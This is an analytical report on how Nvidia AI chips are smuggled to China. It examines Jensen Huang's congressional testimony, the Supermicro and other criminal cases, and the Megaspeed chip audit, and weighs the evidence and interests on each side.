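Buyers were paying nearly twice the list price for smuggled servers in the month Huang spoke, whereas servers that were close to useless should sell at a discount. Some buyers may have been mistaken, but a whole market is unlikely to keep making the same mistake for years. His argument is more plausible for a very large cluster, where one failure can interrupt thousands of chips. It is weak for someone who wants a few servers to run a finished model. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) also found independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from banned hardware.

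High demand in China is hard to reconcile with another argument from American firms, that China already has advanced chips of its own, so selling there does little harm and keeps the firms in the market. Leland Miller of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, told Axios that nobody would attempt a scheme like the one in the Supermicro indictment unless Chinese technology companies were desperate for advanced chips. That may be too strong, since one large scheme does not show that companies across the industry are desperate. But it is hard to believe that buyers who will pay double for Nvidia's chips have little need of them.

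### Huang's testimony in December 2026

On 1 December 2026, members of two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than eleven hours. He mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). But Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Huang admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China and said in his defence that Nvidia had not known. Two days later, under oath, he publicly admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling had occurred.

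This ended Nvidia's general denial, but Huang kept a narrower one about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported more than $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and is under investigation over possible breaches of the export rules. Senator Warren accused him of having lied when he said there was no evidence of diversion. "It was not a lie", he answered. "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His answer covered only Megaspeed, but in May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of *any* diversion, when the Singapore charges were already public.

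Huang's wording on Megaspeed also shifted in two days. In the House he said that the company "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge", while in the Senate he said only that he did not believe it had. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Grilled By Senators From Both Parties* (Bourg, 2026) treats this as perhaps the most significant change in his testimony. The difference seems small, since both versions are qualified. Huang's comments on Nvidia's inspections are more informative. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because its inspectors got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". This does not prove smuggling, but it is a reason for suspicion, and Nvidia had it only weeks after Huang's denial in Taipei.

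Huang also gave up his earlier account of how the market polices itself. Cirrone (2026) reports in *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* that Huang now blamed the many tiers of the supply chain and said Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help it detect where its chips are.

The argument in Congress has since moved to what Nvidia knew. Members of both parties want to see any warnings the government sent Nvidia about Megaspeed. Those warnings could greatly affect Nvidia's legal position and Huang's credibility, but they would not show how many chips are in China unless the government had counted them.

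### Allegations, guesses and interests

The sceptics are right that much of the evidence is unproven. Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga list seven items in their letter as evidence of diversion. Two are the opinions of Kessler and Peters. One concerns Megaspeed, which is under investigation, and another is an unnamed US official's claim that DeepSeek trained a model on Blackwell chips. The other three describe raids, arrests and charges, which are stronger evidence, though a jury may still reject the charges.

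Kessler's own enforcement record has a similar gap. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), his prepared testimony to a House committee that July, he said that BIS had raised its total penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The three settlements and penalties he singled out were for chip-making equipment, chip-design software, and a mixture of microelectronics and car software. His one example about servers with advanced chips was the indictment of three people in the Supermicro case. He did not cite a large penalty for diverting AI chips, and may not have had one to cite yet.

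Sceptics can also reasonably distrust the published totals, because these depend heavily on a guess about the detection rate. For example, 100,000 known diverted chips would imply a total of 400,000 if investigators and reporters have found a quarter of all diverted chips, but only 200,000 if they have found half. Nobody can tell from the known cases which is right. But the total cannot be smaller than the known cases, so anyone who thinks it is tiny has to argue that many of the allegations are false, as well as that the researchers have guessed badly.

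Several of those raising the alarm have something to gain from it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia accused it of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Cotton and Huizenga are promoting their Chip Security Act, which would require makers to build location checks into advanced chips. Kessler's agency wants more investigators, which gives it a reason to say there is a lot to investigate. He described diversion in 2025 while asking Congress for a 133 per cent increase in enforcement funding. In 2026 he asked for another increase, from $122 million to $301 million, and said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

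Those who play down diversion have at least as strong an interest in the dispute as those who warn about it. Nvidia earns money on a chip whether or not the first buyer keeps it, and stricter controls could reduce its sales. Sacks and Kratsios wanted the rest of the world to use American AI technology, and fear of diversion was one of the main objections to that policy. Trade associations have opposed the Chip Security Act by arguing that location checks need validation "at a global deployment scale", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act. An association could make that argument whatever it believed about the amount of smuggling, because it is an objection to the remedy.

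Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more useful than most of the other evidence. Huang had a commercial reason to keep denying that people smuggle his chips, so his admission is stronger evidence than another warning from Kessler would be. CNAS wants tougher enforcement, yet it published a range whose low end would suit Nvidia. Sacks thought racks were easy to track, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes him as saying that companies turn a blind eye.

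## What criminal cases show about chips leaving legal channels

A guilty plea is also a statement against interest, although defendants who plead guilty usually hope for a shorter sentence. Two men and one company have pleaded guilty in the American cases described here, but most of the other charges remain unproven. In a joint statement in mid-November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. The largest investigation by value concerns servers made by Supermicro.

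### The Supermicro indictment

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and a "fixer". Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to violate export-control law, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. The export charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

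According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as though for the firm's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan before they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The servers held H100, H200 and B200 chips, and nobody had a licence to send them to China. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that the company is not a defendant, and its chief executive has said that the three men's conduct deceived the company.

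Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth went to China, all of it between late April and mid-May 2025. They describe the whole arrangement as a scheme to divert servers, so if they are right, the true amount lies somewhere between the two figures. News reports that give $2.5 billion as the value smuggled are using the upper limit.

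Prices in other cases allow a rough conversion of these figures into numbers of chips. The 750 servers in a separate case cost $170 million, or about $227,000 each. One Chinese buyer reportedly agreed to pay $50,000 per H100 in 2024, which would put an eight-chip server at $400,000. At those prices, $510 million would buy between 1,275 and 2,250 servers, holding roughly 10,000 to 18,000 chips. The lower end is more likely, because some of the 750 servers held no controlled chips and B200 servers cost more than H100 servers.

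The Department of Justice says that the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers for inspection. Each dummy presumably replaced a real server, which suggests that thousands were missing. An FBI official quoted in the announcement spoke of "hundreds of servers", but that would be right only if each cost more than $510,000.

### The company in Bangkok

The indictment does not name Company-1. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that it is OBON Corp. of Bangkok, according to *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Star. They also said some of the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba denies any business relationship with OBON or Supermicro and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. When the story appeared, US authorities had not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing,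 and Bloomberg could not reach OBON for comment.

Trade data give some support to the identification of OBON as Company-1. Supermicro audited Company-1 and paused its shipments in October 2024, and The Star reports that OBON's recorded imports of AI servers fell steeply at that time. They climbed again in April and May 2025, when prosecutors say the $510 million of servers went to China. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The import records show servers entering Thailand but not where they went afterwards, so the claim about Alibaba depends only on the anonymous sources.

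The April rush is easily explained by the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect in mid-May and gave anyone routing chips through Thailand a reason to order quickly. An honest Thai cloud firm would have had the same reason, which may be why not everyone who saw the increase found it strange.

OBON was a real company, and The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026) describes it as a public partner in Thailand's national AI strategy. In May 2024 OBON announced that its servers would help launch Siam AI, which later became Nvidia's first official cloud partner in the country. Siam AI says it was not involved in any smuggling and obeys US export law. Its chief executive, who once ran OBON, said he had left OBON when he launched Siam AI and could not comment on the suspicions. A seller who looked up OBON in 2024 would therefore have found that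 it had an official role and a plausible reason to buy AI servers, though perhaps not to buy billions of dollars' worth.

### Why 100 megawatts should have raised doubts

The strongest warning sign was the electricity the servers would need, which a seller can estimate from the order alone. At the prices above, $2.5 billion buys about 6,250 to 11,000 eight-chip servers. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the whole purchase would need roughly 60 to 110 megawatts. Cooling adds more, especially in a hot country. This agrees fairly well with Grunewald's figure of more than 100 megawatts for the Bangkok firm.

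OBON, a little-known company, would therefore have needed a large share of Thailand's few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity, yet Bloomberg described the site the company had announced in 2024 as a small data centre in Bangkok. A 100-megawatt site needs a major grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, and takes a long time to build, so people in the industry would normally know about it well before the servers arrived.

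Innocent explanations could account for part of the gap. A company may buy servers early and store them while it finishes a building. OBON may also have resold some of its servers, since a person familiar with Siam AI's operations told Bloomberg that Siam AI had obtained servers from several suppliers, including OBON. If OBON was partly a reseller, its buildings did not need to hold everything it bought, but its customers in Thailand would still have needed the power to run the servers. Storing billions of dollars of chips for a long time is also expensive, because they quickly lose value as newer models come out.

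*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, says that Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data centre space. Supermicro's compliance staff seem to have asked where the servers would go, since there would otherwise have been little point in forging leases. A call to the landlord or the electricity supplier might have exposed the leases, because neither would have had a reason to lie.

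### How the checks failed

Supermicro's sales to Company-1 reached nearly $100 million in the quarter ending in June 2024, and at one point the firm was Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer. Supermicro's compliance staff audited Company-1 and paused shipments to it that October. They paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

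During another audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with non-working replicas of the servers, and Company-1 paid for one auditor's entertainment. Several days later, about ten months after Supermicro's first pause, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. The $510 million of servers left for China during those ten months. The hold was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment.

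In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out its own inspection. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas for it. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the inspecting officer.

Replicas can fool someone who counts boxes or reads labels, but they could not have fooled an inspector who picked a few machines and asked to see them running. A buyer could refuse that request by saying the data centre is unfinished, but a firm with nowhere to plug in its existing servers has no obvious reason to order hundreds of millions of dollars' worth more.

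### Where the proceedings stand

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, as Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported. Sun also pleaded not guilty at first, but on 8 October he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the original charges. Bloomberg reported in May that Chang had pleaded not guilty too. That was probably a mistake, because the Justice Department called him a fugitive in March and The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that he was still at large in December.

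Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro. If so, prosecutors were still gathering evidence about the company's records months after the indictment.

Sun's plea is the best evidence in the case so far, but it does not by itself establish how many servers reached China, because a conspiracy is a crime whether or not it succeeds. The plea is also not a finding against Liaw, who may argue that Sun and others deceived him as well. Even so, it is hard to see why anyone would set out thousands of replicas if the real servers were still in Thailand.

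### The superseding indictment

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors replaced the March indictment with a broader one that added a fourth person to the case, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who is also a fugitive. Prosecutors say that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says that the defendants diverted servers to China partly for Megaspeed, the Singapore company, and its customers. Five days before the new indictment, Huang had told the Senate that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any chips.

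The most detailed account of the new allegations is Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which its newsroom produced with AI tools from official and agency reports. It says Supermicro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, and Sun then told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Supermicro's checks. Liaw allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf. In April, Liaw allegedly thanked Shao by text "for bringing big business".

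If the messages are genuine, Liaw knew who the real customer was and that his own company had refused to supply it. That would be much stronger evidence of intent than the size of the orders. The messages also suggest that a compliance hold can be easy for a senior insider who wants the sale to evade by replacing the rejected name with another. However, an order for 1,000 servers does not prove that they were delivered, so it would be wrong simply to add them to the $510 million.

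Prosecutors have also given more detail about the customers since March, alleging that one was a Chinese conglomerate with ties to the military.

### Cases that began inside the United States

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas-based investigation. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston-area company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the scheme. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

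At $28,000 to $50,000 a chip, $160 million would buy roughly 3,000 to 6,000 chips. Investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, so much of the $160 million in chips, perhaps $100 million or more, was probably exported. This is a rough guess because the seizures cover the whole investigation. The case is still the firmest evidence of smuggling on a significant scale, because Hsu has admitted to it and the money can be traced to China.

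Prosecutors charged two more men in the same operation. Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, allegedly had workers in American warehouses relabel chips that intermediaries had bought under false pretences. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly arranged for people to inspect the goods without mentioning China. He is also accused of discussing a false story to persuade the authorities to release a detained shipment. Prosecutors say both men worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics firm and of a Chinese AI company.

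A smaller case involves Janford Realtor, a property company in Tampa, Florida, that prosecutors say never did any actual property business. Gerut reports that prosecutors accuse Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li of using it as a front to send 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped a further shipment of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and another of 50 H200s. The 400 A100s have about as much computing power as 16 servers of H100s, which is far too little to affect China's position in AI but would be useful to a university department.

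### The order for 750 servers

In the same month as the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English over the failed attempt to buy 750 servers. According to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026), a copy of the federal announcement, they wanted to get the chips from a Californian hardware company. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* concludes that the company is probably Supermicro, because a redacted purchase order lists a Supermicro server model. Nobody has accused Supermicro of wrongdoing in this case either.

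Gerut reports that 600 of the 750 servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The three had allegedly been working together since May 2023, and used a group chat to discuss prices in China and how to convince compliance staff that the buyers were Thai. When Kelly drafted a message looking for partners, Zheng allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", and later assured him that nobody could use their conversation as evidence.

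This scheme got no chips into China, and it supports Nvidia's claim that due diligence can work. But Zheng and his partners were outsiders, whereas a co-founder of the manufacturer was allegedly helping Company-1, so the compliance staff's success against Zheng is weak evidence of how they would do against Company-1.

### Taiwan and Singapore

In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, with illegally exporting servers that contained B300 chips. The prosecutors gave an unusually exact count of the servers that reached China. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 arrived, 50 through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly. The authorities stopped another 56 in Taiwan.

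At eight chips each, the 74 servers would hold 592 B300s, equivalent to nearly 1,500 H100s. Company staff were supposed to carry out an on-site check of anyone buying more than eight such servers. Prosecutors say the Nvidia manager was the "key figure" in authorising the release of the chips and are seeking the maximum sentence of five years. Supermicro said its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities had led to the arrests of its two former employees.

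The Singapore cases are harder to assess. The earlier one is the false-paperwork case from early 2025. One Singapore defendant, the chief executive of the cloud company Aperia, has pleaded not guilty. In November 2026, prosecutors charged "another executive", a Chinese national, over suspicious purchases of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

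It is unclear whether these cases are linked. The word "another" means only that the new defendant is not one of those already charged, and prosecutors can charge people separately for parts of one scheme. The headline calls the 917 servers smuggled, but the article says only that they may contain Nvidia chips. If each held eight, the total would be about 7,300, making this one of the larger cases. A conviction for false paperwork would show that a buyer had lied to a supplier, but not necessarily that the servers had gone to China.

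| Case | Date of alleged conduct | Chips or value | Route | Status in December 2026, unless noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro and Company-1 | 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion sold; at least $510 million said to have gone to China | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | Sun admitted conspiracy; Liaw denies the charges; Chang at large |
| Orders for Shao | 2025 | More than 1,000 servers ordered | Japanese company as buyer, for China | Alleged; Shao at large |
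| Operation Gatekeeper | October 2024–May 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, shipped or attempted | United States to China and Hong Kong | Admitted by Hsu and Hao Global; alleged against Gong and Yuan (as of December 2025); over $50 million in hardware and cash seized |
| Janford Realtor | From October 2024 | 400 A100s shipped; ten supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Florida, Malaysia and Thailand, China | Alleged (as of May 2026); forfeiture of the H200s sought |
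| Zheng, Kelly and English | From 2023 | 750 servers for $170 million, then 500 more | Planned through Thailand | Alleged (as of May 2026); both orders failed |
| Taiwan | Charged August 2026 | 74 B300 servers arrived; 56 stopped | Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong, or direct | Alleged (as of August 2026) |
| Singapore, three defendants | Charged early 2025 | Servers worth $390 million | Through Singapore | Alleged; Aperia's chief executive denies the charges |
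| Singapore, one defendant | Charged November 2026 | 917 servers | Purchases in Singapore under investigation | Alleged (as of November 2026) |

### What the schemes have in common

In most of these schemes, a little-known company bought the chips and named a false end user, and a broker connected the company with customers in China. The buyer or the first destination was usually in a third country that could receive the chips more easily than China. Thailand appears in three of the American cases, and Japan in both the Taiwanese case and the new allegations against Liaw. Presumably a Japanese buyer attracts less suspicion than one in a country with a reputation for re-exports.

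The false end user is the most consistent feature of these cases. Smugglers do not always need a third country. In the Gatekeeper case, some of the buyers claimed to have American customers, and a sale within the United States needs no export licence. The 16 servers sent from Taiwan went straight to China. Closer attention to Southeast Asia would have done little to stop these shipments.

Several cases also involve people inside the companies that were supposed to do the checking. Huang's argument that customers police themselves does not cover such people. Prosecutors in New York and Taiwan accuse employees of the sellers, who had sales to win and knew what the compliance staff would ask. These cases do not show that such insiders are common, since a corrupt insider may leave more evidence for investigators than an outsider with forged papers. Even so, the cases make a company's written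 policy weak evidence of how it behaves when a large sale is at stake.

### What the cases leave out

The combined headline figures exaggerate how much these cases prove. The Supermicro, Gatekeeper and 750-server cases total $2.83 billion, but prosecutors have specifically alleged shipment to China for at most $670 million of that, less than a quarter, even if every chip in Gatekeeper got through. Much of the rest may also have reached China, but the published charges do not establish this, and the $170 million order did not reach China.

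A shipment can also be diverted from the declared buyer without reaching China. Thieves may steal it on the way, customs officers may seize it, or a broker may sell it to someone who makes a better offer or sell part of it to a customer in another country. Payment from China, as in the Gatekeeper case, makes it more likely that the chips arrived. The strongest evidence would be a diverted chip's serial number found in a Chinese data centre, but an investigator in New York or Taipei has little chance of seeing it.

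Prosecutors cannot count the schemes that nobody has caught. Investigators are more likely to discover a scheme that is large or careless, or one that involves an American company whose records they can demand. Supermicro's servers appear repeatedly in the cases, which could mean that smugglers favoured them or that investigators already looking at the company found more there. A reseller who buys ten servers at a time from a distributor in Malaysia might never come to a US prosecutor's attention. Estimates of the total flow have to allow for undetected schemes, but the cases do not show how large that allowance should be.

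The cases also lag behind current smuggling. A defence lawyer told Gerut that most such investigations take years, and that those now under way may not produce charges for several more. The American indictments of 2026 mostly concern orders from 2023 to 2025, before the recent rise in the price of smuggled servers. Smugglers can gain more from each server at higher prices, but the crackdown that helped raise prices may also have put some of them out of business.

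## Megaspeed and the 50,000 chips that auditors could not find

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Supermicro's compliance staff allegedly refused to supply, seems to have acquired more Nvidia chips than any buyer in the criminal cases. Authorities in the United States, Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia have looked into whether it sent some of them on to China. Prosecutors have not charged it, and it denies wrongdoing. No court has tested the evidence, so most of what outsiders know comes from trade data, press reports and several conflicting counts of the chips.

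### A new company with 136,000 chips

Megaspeed split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, according to TBPN Digest's *Singaporean firm Mega Speed scrutinized by US officials* (2025). It then bought Nvidia servers, put them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented out time on them. Grunewald cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. That is about $34,000 a chip, a believable average for a mix of Hopper and Blackwell models.

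Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, describes Megaspeed's headquarters in a curved glass skyscraper overlooking Marina Bay. New York Times reporters who went there in 2025 found only two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China, as Grunewald recounts. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, tried to find Tan Yong Pong, the Singaporean behind the firm, but could not. The address of a company he owns led them to a co-working space, where a receptionist had no record of the company. Tan has since signed a public statement as Megaspeed's chairman and chief executive.

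A cloud firm can operate with few staff if it pays other companies to run its data centres. Unlike OBON in Bangkok, Megaspeed also had an obvious use for its chips, which was renting them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

Megaspeed may not have met that condition. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and Grunewald says the arrangement looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. Holding collateral does not make a lender an owner, and banks make loans on similar terms. But if Megaspeed's real parent was Chinese, its purchases might have broken the rules even if every chip were still in Malaysia. Counting the chips can therefore help resolve whether Megaspeed smuggled some of them, but not whether it was under Chinese ownership.

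### The American and Singaporean inquiries

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice say that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion. Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed until mid-2025. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

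Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) gives the fullest official account so far. Singapore does not enforce American export controls, so its police and customs officers instead investigated false declarations in the purchase of servers. The companies under investigation had exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether anyone had then sent them elsewhere.

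On 24 June 2025, BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The US government calls the visit a joint enforcement action with Singaporean officers, while Singapore calls it a voluntary check and says it first learned of any US interest in the company at that time. Neither government has said what the inspectors found.

The Singapore police interviewed Alice Huang on the same day and impounded her passport. They also asked Supermicro for information about the servers, but they say the company gave limited cooperation. Singapore asked American officials for help on 7 July and has repeated the request several times since September 2025, but has received little. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them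 inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore.

This outcome is weak evidence that Megaspeed did nothing wrong. The police were investigating paperwork in Singapore, could not get much of what they wanted from the supplier, and needed records from other countries to trace the servers. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed in late November that the investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

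In the United States, the Justice Department took the lead after the June check. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused its inquiry at prosecutors' request. This does not necessarily mean a retreat, since prosecutors often ask a regulator to stand aside to avoid interfering with a criminal case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

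The two departments publicly confirmed the criminal investigation on 16 November 2026 and promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". They also said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) notes that they did not specify which reports they meant. The investigation's progress is hard to judge. CBS News reports that on 3 December Jensen Huang told senators he did not recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about chip smuggling. Investigators may prefer to question the head of a large supplier late in a case, but by December the Justice Department had led this one for more than a year.

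American officials also suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. The suspicion may explain why the case gets so much attention, but it doesn't show where the chips are.

### Imports after the sales ban

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has kept the ban in place. But *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found at least 17,544 GB300s, a Blackwell product, among Megaspeed's imports in Malaysian trade records for November 2025, five months into the ban. Together they were worth about $787 million.

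Nvidia says that Commerce has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the ban. But 17,544 chips would fill more than 240 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, far too many to be spares. They are also unlikely to have been old stock, because customers began to receive GB300 systems only around the middle of 2025. Even if Nvidia stopped its own sales, the chips still reached Megaspeed, perhaps because a server maker completed an order placed before the ban or because another company bought the machines on Megaspeed's behalf.

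Nvidia's representatives have also given different reasons for the ban. Jensen Huang told the Senate that Megaspeed had made Nvidia's inspectors suspicious. Around August 2026, however, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call whom Stanciuc cites. But the New York Times report on Megaspeed did not appear until October 2025, four months after the ban. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia also told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not, which would be an odd thing to stress if it had already cut the company off in June.

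Teter also told the official that Alice Huang was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she claimed. But six months earlier, the Singapore police had concluded that she was one of the company's main controllers and had tried to hide it.

In November 2026 Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, which Grunewald describes as a public stamp of approval. A data centre owner or lender who checked Nvidia's list of partners would not have learned that Nvidia refused to sell to Megaspeed.

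### What Nvidia counted

In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed's chips at the US government's request. According to Grunewald, it found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Stanciuc instead says that Nvidia gave American officials a figure that was 50,000 too low for the chips Megaspeed had bought through server makers and other hardware partners.

The difference matters because it is more worrying if auditors looked for the chips and could not find them than if they never knew the chips existed. The dates fit Stanciuc's version better. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, which would have been true as far as it knew if its list contained only 86,000 chips. In December, when Bloomberg was preparing to publish the higher import total, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing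 hardware there. The GB300s that arrived in November may account for 17,544 of the 50,000, since a list of sales that stopped at the June ban would have left them out.

If this is what happened, Nvidia failed to notice that more than a third of Megaspeed's chips were missing from its figures, rather than losing track of 50,000 chips it had once located. That would be less incriminating for Megaspeed, but it would do more to undermine Nvidia's claim to know its customers.

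Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips, while Jensen Huang has said that it "counted every one". The first statement could still leave many chips unaccounted for, since 1 per cent of 136,000 is 1,360. Nvidia has not said how many it found in the extra warehouses. At the average price, 50,000 chips would have cost about $1.7 billion, and a cloud firm earns nothing from chips in storage. Megaspeed may have been waiting for a data centre to open, as fast-growing firms often do. But chips in boxes are easier to move than chips in use, and harder for a visitor to tell from replicas.

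Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they held none of Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia would not discuss the discrepancy with Bloomberg, according to Stanciuc. The two operators may not have known that the servers were Megaspeed's, because it could have rented space through another firm or under a subsidiary's name. Otherwise, Nvidia's description of its audit was wrong about both operators, and its count of 86,000 chips is less certain too.

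Someone outside Nvidia needs to confirm the company's assurances about Megaspeed.

### The racks in Indonesia

In 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary because the FBI had asked for help tracing the chips. Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, attributes this to a senior Indonesian official who declined to be named. The police found no AI chips, only server racks that looked as though they had never been unpacked.

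How much this means depends on where the auditors looked. The subsidiary works from another company's office on the fifth floor of a Jakarta tower, where nobody would expect to find thousands of AI chips. It also rents space in a large data centre on an industrial estate east of the city. Soeriaatmadja refers to a search of the office and another at the estate. If the chips were supposed to be in the data centre and were not, that would be a serious finding. Even then, racks could be unused because Megaspeed had delayed or abandoned a project.

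The official said that most of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed bought had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet. This is the most direct allegation of smuggling against the company from any government official, but it comes from one anonymous person describing what others believe. The Indonesian police would not confirm it.

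The official's account also fits poorly with the other evidence. Singapore says the servers went to Malaysia, and Bloomberg found the GB300s in Malaysian records. The servers could have gone on from Malaysia to Indonesia, but that would not explain why Nvidia found, or thought it had found, 86,000 chips elsewhere. It is also hard to believe that a private jet carried more than a small part of the hardware. At about 200 kilograms for an eight-chip server, 50,000 chips would weigh some 1,250 tonnes. A large business jet might carry three tonnes, so the smugglers would have needed more than 400 flights. A big cargo plane could have done it in about a dozen, or the smugglers could have taken the chips out of the servers to save weight.

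| Who | When | What they reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, from trade data | Imports to November 2025 | At least 136,000 chips imported | Grunewald |
| Nvidia's audit | Late 2025 | About 86,000 chips found | Grunewald |
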